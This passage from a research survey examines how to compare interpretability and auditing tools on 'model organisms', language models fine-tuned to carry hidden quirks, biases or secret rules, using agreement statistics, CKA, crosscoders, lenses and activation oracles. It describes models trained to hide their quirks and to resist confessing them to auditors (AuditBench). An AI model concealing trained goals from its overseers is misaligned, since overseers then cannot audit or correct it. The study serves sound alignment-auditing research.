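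Matching the rates makes kappa easier to interpret. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that copies another's response on some share of prompts and otherwise responds independently at the same rate. Kappa then equals the share of copied responses. This interpretation doesn't hold when the rates differ. Models with rates of 30% and 60% can agree on at most 70% of prompts, against 46% by chance, so their kappa can't exceed 0.44 even if the second model shows the quirk on every prompt where the first does.

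Even models trained in the same way have a kappa well below 1. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a pattern in which independently trained classifiers disagree about as often as they err. Two binary classifiers with 90% accuracy would thus disagree on about 10% of cases, compared with 18% if their errors were independent, which gives a kappa of 0.44. A researcher who finds a kappa of 0.4 between a DPO variant and an SFT variant should compare it with the kappa between two DPO runs before attributing the disagreement to the training method.

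Commercial models with similar refusal rates also refuse different prompts. In *FalseReject* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Both percentages count the same shared refusals, so GPT-4.5 refused only about 0.77 / 0.67 = 1.15 times as many prompts as Claude.

### Separating real disagreement from noise

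A model that samples its answers doesn't always respond to the same prompt in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to refuse flipped between repeated samples at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

Suppose half of the military prompts concern the navy, and two models both mention submarines in 55% of their answers to naval prompts and 5% of their answers to the others. Their dispositions are identical, and both have an overall rate of 30%. But they agree on only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of naval prompts and 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the others. They therefore agree on 70.5% of all prompts, which gives a kappa of 0.30. Two sets of answers sampled from the same model would also have a kappa of 0.30.

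Sampling each model twice allows a correction:

corrected agreement = κ(A, B) / √( κ(A, A) × κ(B, B) )

In the example this is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1. If model B's percentages were reversed, so that it favored the non-naval prompts, the result would be −1. The correction works because kappa is a rescaled covariance, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) derives in a comparison of vision models with people. For two models with the same rate, the corrected figure is the correlation across prompts between their probabilities of showing the behavior. This figure becomes unstable if a model has nearly the same probability on every prompt, because its kappa with itself is then close to zero.

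Estimating kappa precisely also takes many prompts. In Klein and colleagues' simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, close to the number of prompts in the Lottery suite (435). The interval was wider when rates were near 0% or 100%, so the Italian-food variants, with rates around 12%, would need more prompts than the cake variants for the same precision.

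Yes-or-no labels also hide differences in what the models do. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers to a question as agreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Error consistency would therefore record agreement between different answers in about 40% of those cases.

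Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, replaced the labels with each model's probabilities for the answer options. Their measure, CAPA, takes the observed agreement on a question to be

Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

which is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer. They then average over questions and correct for chance as kappa does. CAPA was built for multiple-choice questions. For a quirk in free text, the nearest equivalent is to estimate each prompt's probability from several samples, and to record separately which form of the quirk appears.

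Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is surprising, since models may succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones. When they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they estimated it using only OpenAI's models, those models no longer seemed alike, because every tendency they shared was counted as a property of the questions.

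Quirks raise the same problem. OLMo mentioned submarines on some prompts even before quirk training, and its variants may agree on those prompts for that reason alone. Using the variants to estimate how likely each prompt is to elicit a mention of submarines would repeat the mistake in the OpenAI example. A researcher can better estimate this by sampling the base model several times per prompt, then compute kappa only on prompts where the base model rarely mentions submarines.

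### Five measures of what else training changed

Models that agree on every prompt can still differ in everything the prompts don't test. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each model organism with its base model on five measures:

- Behavior: the rate with the trigger and the rate without it.
- Knowledge: accuracy on MMLU and, for medical models, on 100 general medical questions.
- Chat quality: a judge's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks.
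- Naturalness of reasoning: both models solve grade-school math problems, and a judge who has seen examples from each guesses which model wrote a given solution. An accuracy of 50% means that the judge can't tell them apart. Only problems that both models solved count, so correctness gives nothing away.
- Naturalness of activations: the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary web text, translated into words. The score falls with the share of words that a judge links to the quirk.

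Of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed, all had measured the behavior rate, and none had fully reported chat quality.

The OLMo cake variants show how models with matching quirk rates can still differ. The table combines quirk rates from Szablewski and colleagues with other measurements from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Quirk rate | MMLU | Chat quality (of 10) | Judge's accuracy on reasoning | Quirk-related words in activations |
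|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2% | 38.6% | 5.34 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 39.3% | 5.59 | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixed DPO | 29.7% | 37.8% | 5.01 | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Unmixed DPO | 28.5% | 39.2% | 5.30 | 48.2% | 0.1% |
| Mixed transcripts | 29.0% | 37.2% | 3.85 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Unmixed transcripts | 30.6% | 39.6% | 5.14 | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| Mixed documents | 24.4% | 38.5% | 5.15 | 53.8% | 25.2% |
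| Unmixed documents | 23.4% | 38.6% | 5.24 | 49.8% | 22.5% |

The chat scores have margins of about half a point, so only the mixed-transcript variant is clearly worse than the base model. The last column separates the document-trained variants from all the others. Even on web text unrelated to baking, about a quarter of the words decoded from their activations concern the quirk.

### The Pando models

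Pando is a collection of model organisms released by Zhong and colleagues in 2026. Each one reads a description of a car and follows a hidden rule to answer yes or no on whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree with one to four levels that may use the brand, price or other attributes.

Wang and colleagues took 80 of these SFT models and used DPO to train a new version of each from the same base model, with the same rule and number of training examples. They required at least 95% accuracy on held-out cases, as Zhong and colleagues had. The released SFT models kept 85.7% of the base model's chat quality and scored 46.7% on naturalness of reasoning, meaning the judge recognized their solutions about 77% of the time. The DPO versions kept about 94% of the chat quality and scored about 88% on naturalness.

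In the test of interpretability tools, one language model read ten of a Pando model's decisions along with a tool's output and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second applied that rule to 90 new cases. For the logit lens, changes in the four measures other than behavior explained 25% of the variation in how much the tool's success changed after retraining, beyond what tree depth explained. The tool improved most where knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. In one model whose rule depended mainly on the brand, "BMW" appeared among the top ten words 64 times after retraining, up from 13, in the cases where a BMW led to a "no". The inferred rule's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

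Wang and colleagues tested eight other methods, including two baselines without a tool. Only circuit tracing showed a significant relationship, and that relationship did not hold when they left out individual models.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of the released models alone shows how rule complexity can produce a misleading correlation between a model's quality and how easy it is to read. Models with better knowledge and chat quality seemed easier to read with nearly every tool. But a baseline that never looked inside the model also did better on them. It saw only ten decisions, all correct applications of the rule, so the model's chat quality can't have helped it. Some three-level decision trees reduce to a single condition, such as whether the car is used. Simple rules like these are easier to guess, and training them into a model does less damage to its knowledge and chat quality. Once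 they accounted for how well a one-condition rule could predict the decisions, none of the correlations remained significant.

They argue that the before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because each rule stays the same. That removes any constant effect of complexity, but complexity may also affect how much a model changes. Complex rules did more damage under SFT, so there was more to recover, and the logit lens may also have had more room to improve on them. Adjusting for tree depth only partly accounts for this, since trees of equal depth vary in complexity.

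### The Lottery models again

Wang and colleagues also reran the logit lens and activation oracles on 19 of the OLMo Lottery variants. After they subtracted each quirk's average, the logit lens's success correlated with MMLU at +0.76, with chat quality at +0.61 and with naturalness of reasoning at +0.58. Quirks were thus easier to read in less damaged models, which seems odd, but the result depends on the tool. When the logit lens read the difference between a variant and its base model instead of the variant's own activations, the correlation with MMLU was only +0.16. For activation oracles, the correlations with MMLU were −0.08 and −0.31, with intervals that included zero.

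The training method accounts for most of the +0.76 correlation between MMLU and logit lens scores. A randomly chosen DPO variant beats a randomly chosen SFT variant on MMLU with probability 0.90 and on the logit lens with probability 0.96. These gaps alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55, even if the two scores were unrelated among variants trained with the same method. The rest may reflect an effect of capability within each method, but 19 models are too few to establish one.

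### The medical models

The evidence from the 163 medical models is the most mixed. All of them passed the thresholds for their bias, but the DPO models kept 88% to 99% of the base model's medical accuracy, depending on the bias, while the SFT models kept only 74% to 89%. Penalizing SFT for moving away from the base model's probabilities did not close the gap.

The models also differed in how often their written reasoning revealed the bias. When they chose the biased answer, the race-bias models used the patient's race in their reasoning 79% of the time, the gender-bias models used gender 44% of the time, and the age-bias models used age only 9% of the time. An AI auditor that questioned the models found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Such differences in reasoning could distort a comparison of auditing tools even when the models' behavior is equal, because a tool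 has little to add when a model's reasoning already reveals the bias.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether a healthier model is easier to read. They measured the share of words from the Jacobian lens that related to the bias, and correlated it with the other measures:

| Bias | Models | MMLU | Chat quality | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | 59 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
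| Age | 43 | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

The paper highlights the −0.40 for gender and the +0.49 for race, which concern different measures. The contrast also holds on a single measure, where the correlation with chat quality is positive for race and negative for the other two biases.

Two opposing effects could explain why the correlation changes sign. Heavier training damages a model and probably also strengthens the trace of the bias, so more damaged models would be easier to read. But DPO does less damage than SFT and, at least in the Lottery suite, leaves a quirk that is easier to read with the logit lens, which would favor the less damaged models. The sign would then depend on whether the models in a set differ more in how heavily they were trained or in the training method. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and their correlations don't control for how far each model's behavior rate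 exceeds the threshold.

The 163 models also provide weaker evidence than 163 independent models would, because 58 of them are versions of DPO models scaled back toward the base model, and several can come from the same original. The links between the measures and actual audits are weaker still, since only one of 60 correlations with the auditor's scores remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

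### Whether the measures capture realism

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that their measures are only proxies for realism, which developers could learn to satisfy without making their models more realistic. A more specific problem is that the measure of reasoning treats any departure from the base model as unnatural. Models trained only on ordinary chat data, with no bias, scored 0.81 to 0.86 on it, where 1 means indistinguishable from the base model. Mixing chat data into the quirk training had a similar effect, partly because the models picked up the chat data's formatting. With one dataset, bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of solutions, up from 1.5%, a change in style that a commercial update could easily produce.

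Other kinds of damage do not show up in any of the five measures. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that 15.2% of completions from document-trained AuditBench models mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, many of them in response to prompts unrelated to AI. The post also reports that model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than their base models. Commenters disputed how much this matters, arguing that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less often. An AuditBench developer added that the broken reasoning found in some models probably came from a training format that left reasoning out.

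### Matching on more variables

Models matched on chat quality, knowledge and other metrics as well as on the behavior rate can still differ on something else, however many metrics are matched. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) formally defines this situation, in which two models are within a tolerance of each other on every listed metric but differ by more than a tolerance on another.

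Each new criterion also leaves fewer models. If 40% of the candidates pass each criterion independently, 100 candidates shrink to 40, then 16, then about 6. Real criteria overlap, so the decline is usually slower, but Wang and colleagues' two thresholds on behavior alone eliminated 73% of their candidates. Szablewski and colleagues also required that a language model reading a variant's ordinary output be unable to guess the quirk. The OLMo submarine variants trained on documents failed this test. The team excluded them, their Gemma counterparts and the students distilled from any of them, which left the submarine quirk with five training methods instead of seven.

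Showing that the models match also gets harder as tests are added. If each equivalence test has an 80% chance of passing two truly equal models (80% power), and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To bring the overall chance back to 80%, each test needs about 95% power, which requires more prompts.

Training affects all of these variables, so matching on any of them can introduce the same post-treatment bias as matching on the behavior rate. Naturalness of activations is the worst variable to match on, because it is itself a measure of internals. A researcher who matched the document-trained cake variants with the DPO variants on naturalness would remove the difference she set out to study.

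A researcher does better to hold constant what she sets before training, such as the base model, the format of the examples and whether they include ordinary chat. She can then match models on the behavior rate alone, report the other measures beside it, and repeat the comparison without the visibly damaged models. If a tool's advantage on one method disappears without those models, damage may explain the advantage, though the smaller sample could also have hidden it.

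## Comparing the internals once behavior is matched

Two models with matched behavior can look alike or different internally, depending on the input text, reference model, and measure a researcher uses.

### Which text to run

If two submarine variants each write their own answer to a question about naval history, and only one answer mentions submarines, their activations will differ partly because the words differ. Running identical text through both models avoids this. If the models divide text into tokens the same way, a researcher can also subtract one model's activations from the other's, token by token.

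A model's own answers are still the right text for some purposes, such as testing a probe that will monitor the model in use. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text, the researcher can run the answers from each variant, A and B, through both variants. Comparing A's activations with B's on A's answers shows the effect of the model, and comparing A's activations on the two sets of answers shows the effect of the text.

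Szablewski and colleagues ran 10,000 exchanges from OLMo's chat training data through each variant and its reference model. They applied the logit lens to the last three tokens of each prompt and the first 32 of each response. The responses came from the dataset, so every variant processed the same words.

The text that the models read can be about the quirk's trigger or something unrelated. Trigger prompts show the quirk in operation, but if the trigger is war, for example, any model that reads about war will have activations related to it. Szablewski and colleagues had this problem when they tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labeled concepts called features. On trigger prompts, the features of the untrained Gemma model already scored above the level expected from noise. Subtracting the reference model's activations removes most of this effect.

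A sign of the quirk on unrelated text can't come from the topic, so it must be a trace that is present even when the quirk is not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in the first five tokens of random web pages, where the text barely has a topic yet. The paper attributes them to overfitting. Removing a trace made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Two variants could therefore produce a quirk by the same mechanism when triggered, while only one leaves a trace on unrelated text. Averaging the results on trigger text and unrelated text would hide this difference.

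### Which reference model to use

If h is a variant's activation at some token and h₀ is the reference model's, the difference δ = h − h₀ contains everything that changed between the two models. By default, Szablewski and colleagues use the variants' nearest common ancestor as the reference. This is a checkpoint from before the ordinary DPO stage, so δ includes the effects of ordinary DPO as well as those of the quirk.

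The alternative reference is a sibling model trained with ordinary DPO in a separate run without quirk data. Comparing against it should cancel most of the effect of ordinary DPO, but not chance differences between the two runs. Oracle and steering results were often similar with both references, but logit lens results differed widely. The checkpoint that the post-hoc variants started from would be a cleaner reference for them, but the integrated variant was not trained from that checkpoint.

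A researcher can also subtract one matched variant from another:

δ_A − δ_B = (h_A − h₀) − (h_B − h₀) = h_A − h_B

Taking the difference between the two variants cancels the reference and any change that both training methods made in the same way. If the variants represent submarines identically, a tool applied to this difference should find nothing about submarines. The difference is therefore useful for testing directly whether the methods differ, but poor for discovering the quirk.

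### Linear CKA

To calculate linear CKA, a researcher runs n inputs through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. She puts them in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input, and subtracts each column's average. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the similarity of every pair of inputs in each model, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

Take two models with two neurons each and four sentences:

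| Sentence about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Tanks | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Cake | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Pasta | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Both models separate war from food, but only A separates submarines from tanks. The sums are Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = 16, Σ Kᵢⱼ² = 20 and Σ Lᵢⱼ² = 16, so CKA is 16 / √(20 × 16) = 0.89. Tripling the first neuron's response in both models raises CKA to 0.998, even though B still doesn't separate submarines from tanks. The largest differences between inputs dominate the score, so CKA can easily miss a quirk that depends on a small difference.

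CKA doesn't change if all of a model's activations are rotated or multiplied by the same number. It also doesn't change if training adds a fixed vector to every activation, because subtracting the column averages removes that vector. Steering and the logit lens do pick up the vector when they work on average differences, so two variants could have a CKA of 1 and very different logit lens results.

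*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) tested common similarity measures on 19 vision models. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which measures how much two representations still differ after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible, agreed most closely with how similarly the models behaved. This is a good reason to use them for predicting behavior, but a weaker reason to use them for finding internal differences between models that already behave alike.

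### What distorts CKA

Even unrelated models have a CKA above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For independent random activations with n inputs and d neurons in each model, it is roughly d / (n + d), or 0.67 for 1,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons. Real activations vary mostly along fewer than d directions, which lowers this figure.

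Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its rows no longer correspond to the other model's, and recompute the score many times. If τ is the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(CKA − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if CKA is below τ. With τ = 0.70, a CKA of 0.80 becomes 0.33. The correction can change conclusions. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

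Shuffling tests only whether two models are related at all, and two variants of OLMo are already known to be. It also doesn't correct for the tendency of similar inputs to produce similar activations in almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues had described this problem in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier, and the networks' first layers had a CKA of 0.99. The original classifier and a fine-tuned copy had a CKA of only 0.95.

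Cui and colleagues correct for this by computing the inputs' own similarity matrix, K₀, and subtracting as much of it as a regression can explain:

K′ = K − αK₀

They did the same for L and calculated CKA from what was left. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the related pair's to 0.72, which is the expected order. The correction mostly helps in early layers. In another test, they used it to identify all the related pairs of networks in the first four of eight blocks of layers, but at most 4% in the last four. For language models, a researcher would also have to decide how to measure the similarity of two texts.

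*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a problem that the correction doesn't solve. In its simplest example, the inputs are points on a circle, and each of four neurons responds most strongly to one direction, with the preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle loses no information, because a linear readout can still recover every point exactly. But it changes how similar the activations for two points are. For some pairs of points 90 degrees apart, the similarity ranges from 0 to 0.5 depending on the angle of rotation.

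Two such networks, one turned by 45 degrees relative to the other, have a linear CKA of about 0.94 on inputs spread evenly around the circle, although they are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike. Cui and colleagues' correction makes the problem worse by lowering the score to almost zero. It removes the part of each similarity matrix that resembles the inputs' own, which is the part the networks share. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also find the dependence in networks trained on images. Text has few exact symmetries of this kind, so language models may be less affected.

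### Crosscoders

A low CKA shows that two models differ but not in what respect. A crosscoder is meant to show which concepts differ. It learns one dictionary of features for both models. For each text, it calculates how strongly each feature j is active, fⱼ, and uses the same value for both models. Each feature also has two vectors, one per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs a model's activation by adding up that model's vectors, each multiplied by fⱼ. Training minimizes

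‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ ( ‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_tuned,j‖ )

where ĥ is the reconstruction, d is a feature's vector, and ‖·‖ is length. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active features small. If a feature's vector for the base model has shrunk to almost nothing, the usual reading is that fine-tuning created the concept.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that the penalty can produce this pattern even when the base model also has the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 1.00 to the tuned model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and λ = 0.4. For a contribution of size c, the crosscoder records the value u that minimizes (c − u)² + 0.4u, which is c − 0.2, or zero if c is smaller than 0.2. It therefore records 0.80 for the tuned model and zero for the base model.

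Quirk training could easily just strengthen a concept the model already has, and a crosscoder might still mark that concept as new. For example, OLMo sometimes mentioned submarines before quirk training, so it presumably already had the concept.

The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two. Because its penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two vectors, one shared feature is penalized as much as two separate ones, each used by a single model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a penalty on the length of the two vectors concatenated wouldn't encourage exclusive features in this way. In preliminary work at Anthropic, they also found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. When they forced the models to share some features and penalized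 those less, most of the exclusive ones became interpretable.

Minder and colleagues test for false positives by measuring how well the vector of a feature found only in the tuned model explains the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. If the vector explains much of either part, the base model probably already had the concept. In a crosscoder comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features failed this test. A crosscoder that replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule keeping only the most active features in each batch of texts largely avoided the problem. Anyone comparing the number of new features in a DPO variant and an SFT variant should use that design or run the test.

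### Putting the difference into words

Applied to an activation difference, the logit lens normalizes it and multiplies it by the matrix W that turns final activations into scores for words:

p = softmax( W · norm(δ) )

Szablewski and colleagues take the 100 most probable tokens at each position, and a judge, who knows the quirk, marks the ones relevant to it. The position's score is the total probability of the marked tokens. If "submarine" has a probability of 0.20 and "naval" 0.05, and nothing else is relevant, the position scores 0.25. A layer's score is the average over positions. They score the Jacobian lens the same way. At the last layer the two lenses are identical by construction, so their agreement there isn't independent confirmation.

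An activation oracle receives the difference as part of its own input. Karvonen and colleagues put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, after its second layer, add the difference to the activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · δ / ‖δ‖

The oracle learned to interpret such vectors from about a million examples, which included answering questions about a model's hidden instructions and predicting nearby text. All the examples used activations from the original model, never from a fine-tuned one.

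In the Lottery suite, the differences come from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks, and the oracle writes 50 descriptions for each prompt and layer. An investigator, a language model that isn't told the quirk, reads 250 descriptions at a time and guesses what fine-tuning changed. One judge checks whether the guess has the right topic, and another checks the details.

The researchers steer the variant while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, such as a request for a story. They do this by adding the largest multiple of the average difference that keeps its text coherent. An investigator compares the steered and unsteered answers and guesses the quirk, and a judge grades the guess from 1 to 5.

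The investigators have a harder job than the judges of the two lenses, who already know the quirk. A lens can score well because of words that suggest the quirk only to someone who knows it, while a good oracle or steering score means that someone who didn't know the quirk could find it.

All these tools discard the size of the difference δ. The logit lens normalizes it, the oracle rescales it to match h, and steering scales it up as far as coherence allows. If training moves one variant's activations twice as far as another's in the same direction, the two should get nearly the same scores. The scores depend on how much of δ concerns the quirk relative to everything else that training changed, and matching quirk rates doesn't equalize that proportion. A researcher who wants to know whether one method changes the model more has to report the length of δ separately.

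### Interchange interventions

A tool may detect the concept of submarines in activations that don't contribute to the quirk. Researchers can test whether part of the activations causes a behavior by copying that part from one run of the model into another, which is called an interchange intervention.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a variant detects whether a question's subject is military and, if so, mentions submarines. She runs it on a question about infantry tactics (the source) and one about gardening (the target). She then replaces the part of the target's activation that supposedly encodes the subject with the same part of the source's activation. If she is right, the variant should mention submarines in its answer about gardening.

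The relevant part is usually spread over many neurons, so she first applies a rotation Q that gathers it into a few coordinates. If D selects those coordinates, the new activation is

ĥ = Qᵀ [ (1 − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source ]

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) showed how to learn Q by gradient descent. The usual score is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also uses this score.

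Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to two models. He learns a rotation for each and copies the selected coordinates from one model into the other:

ĥ_B = Q_Bᵀ [ (1 − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ]

If copying from A to B and from B to A works as well as copying within each model, the two models encode the information interchangeably. If only copying within a model works, they probably encode it differently. Grant requires both directions because an older method, model stitching, learns a one-way map from one model's activations to the other's, and such a map can work even between networks trained on notably different tasks.

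Matched variants of one base model started with the same coordinates, so the researcher can run a stricter test by first trying a single rotation for both. She should also test that rotation on new pairs of prompts and repeat the search on the base model, because a flexible enough search might find something in any network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. But another algorithm may fit equally well. The combined activation may also be unlike anything the model produces on its own, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

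### Noise floors

As with prompt-by-prompt agreement, a researcher should compare the difference between two methods with the difference between two runs of the same method. If two DPO runs have a CKA of 0.97 with each other, a CKA of 0.96 between a DPO run and an SFT run is weak evidence that the two methods produce different internals.

When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake variants, tool scores varied much less between data orderings than between methods. But their tools scored lowest on the cake quirk, and scores close to zero have little room to vary, so scores for the submarine variants might vary more. Changing only the order of the data also leaves out other sources of variation, such as which examples are in the training set.

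To measure how often a tool reports a quirk that isn't there, which retraining doesn't show, the team applied each quirk's judge to models with a different quirk. When the submarine judge graded guesses about the cake and Italian food models, the noise floors for activation oracles at layer 7 were 3.6% and 6.4%. Nearly all the false positives came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. At layer 14, the noise floor was 0%.

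These floors are estimated from few data points, so a score just above one is weak evidence. For the sparse autoencoders, each floor was based on seven scores. Some floors were above all seven, and others were below several of them.

Reporting the best layer raises scores further. The suite's main results give each variant's highest score over two layers for oracles and three for steering and the lenses, and Wang and colleagues do the same when they rerun two of the tools. If two layers have the same true score and each measurement has an independent standard error of 5 points, the higher measurement will be 2.8 points too high on average. With three such layers, the bias is 4.2 points. The bias nearly disappears when one layer is clearly better than the others, so it may not cancel when two variants are compared. Szablewski and colleagues note that their confidence intervals for the oracles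 don't account for this selection or for many verdicts relying on the same evidence.

The problem is worse for CKA if a researcher reports the most similar pair of layers, since two 16-layer models have 256 pairs. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately is not enough. They repeatedly apply the same shuffle to all of a model's layers, take the maximum similarity each time, and compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data. For the other tools, it is simpler to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

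### Testing for a shared mechanism without describing it

Interchange interventions need a hypothesis about what the model computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models solve a task by the same algorithm, without requiring a description of that algorithm.

They start by finding the parts of each model that don't matter for the task. Changing or disabling those parts gives altered copies that should still use the same algorithm. They then ask whether one copy of model A has representations closer to another copy of A than to a copy of B, and repeat the question with the roles reversed. If A and B use the same algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time. With a and b as the shares of yes answers in the two directions, the score, which they call congruity, is

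1 − | a + b − 1 |

The measure is 1 when copies of the same model are closer 50% of the time in both directions, 0.7 when they are closer 60% of the time in one direction and 70% in the other, and 0 when they are always closer.

Sun and Toneva compared the internals of networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their behavior was closely matched. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

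They also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that traced the circuits by hand and found that the two families use different ones.

The method requires knowing which components matter, though not a description of the algorithm. For quirks such as the submarine habit, a researcher would have to identify those components first. Two variants of one base model also have far more in common than GPT-2 and Pythia. Altering their unimportant parts might change the representations more than the choice of training method did, in which case congruity would be high even if the variants produced the quirk differently. A researcher could check for this by training two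 variants to use different triggers.

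## What tools find in model organisms with equal quirk rates

Interpretability tools find a quirk easily in some model organisms and hardly at all in others, depending on the training method, even when the models show the quirk about equally often. Most of the evidence comes from the Lottery suite. Two earlier studies found that some model organisms are much easier to interpret than others, but neither matched the models on behavior.

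### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines 33 model organisms built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents, six learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, and six learned to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

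The researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each organism and its original model, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used Patchscope to turn each average difference into words. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and records what the model predicts next. At the most revealing of the five token positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the topic of the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model.

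An AI investigator then received these words, along with text that each organism wrote while the researchers steered it with the same differences. The investigator described what the organism had learned, and a judge graded the description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. For comparison, other investigators could only chat with the models.

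| Investigator | Questions it could ask | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to come from narrow training data. When the researchers compared three ordinary chat models with their base versions, they found little or no trace of the chat training. Vision models fine-tuned on more varied datasets of food, medical or satellite images had only faint traces. The narrow traces are also hard to mask with other training. The investigator did about as well when the researchers compared an organism with the model from before chat training, which added all the changes from chat training to the difference.

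The study can't establish which training methods leave the clearest traces, because the researchers used each method to train different quirks. For example, the document-trained models hold false beliefs, while the models trained on conversations play a word game. The researchers also did not match the organisms on how strongly they show their quirks.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each quirk in several ways to separate the effects of the quirk from those of the training method. AuditBench has 14 quirks, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and each appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the quirk from transcripts, and two from documents about fictional tests in which a model showed it. In each pair, one version then had SFT on answers that don't confess to the quirk. The other had KTO, which learns from separate good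 and bad examples, so it was also trained away from answers that do confess.

An AI investigator interviewed each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each interview with ten guesses. An interview counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator's average success rate was 51.3% on the document-trained models with SFT against confessing, and 22.2% on the transcript-trained models with KTO.

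Much of that gap exists because some models reveal more in conversation, which has nothing to do with their internals. To isolate what interpretability tools add, we can compare the investigator's success with and without them on the same models. The tools that use a model's internals helped on the document-trained models with SFT but not on the transcript-trained ones. On the models with KTO, these tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. A tool can lower the success rate by giving the investigator false leads. For example, steering models toward honesty often made them falsely confess to misbehavior.

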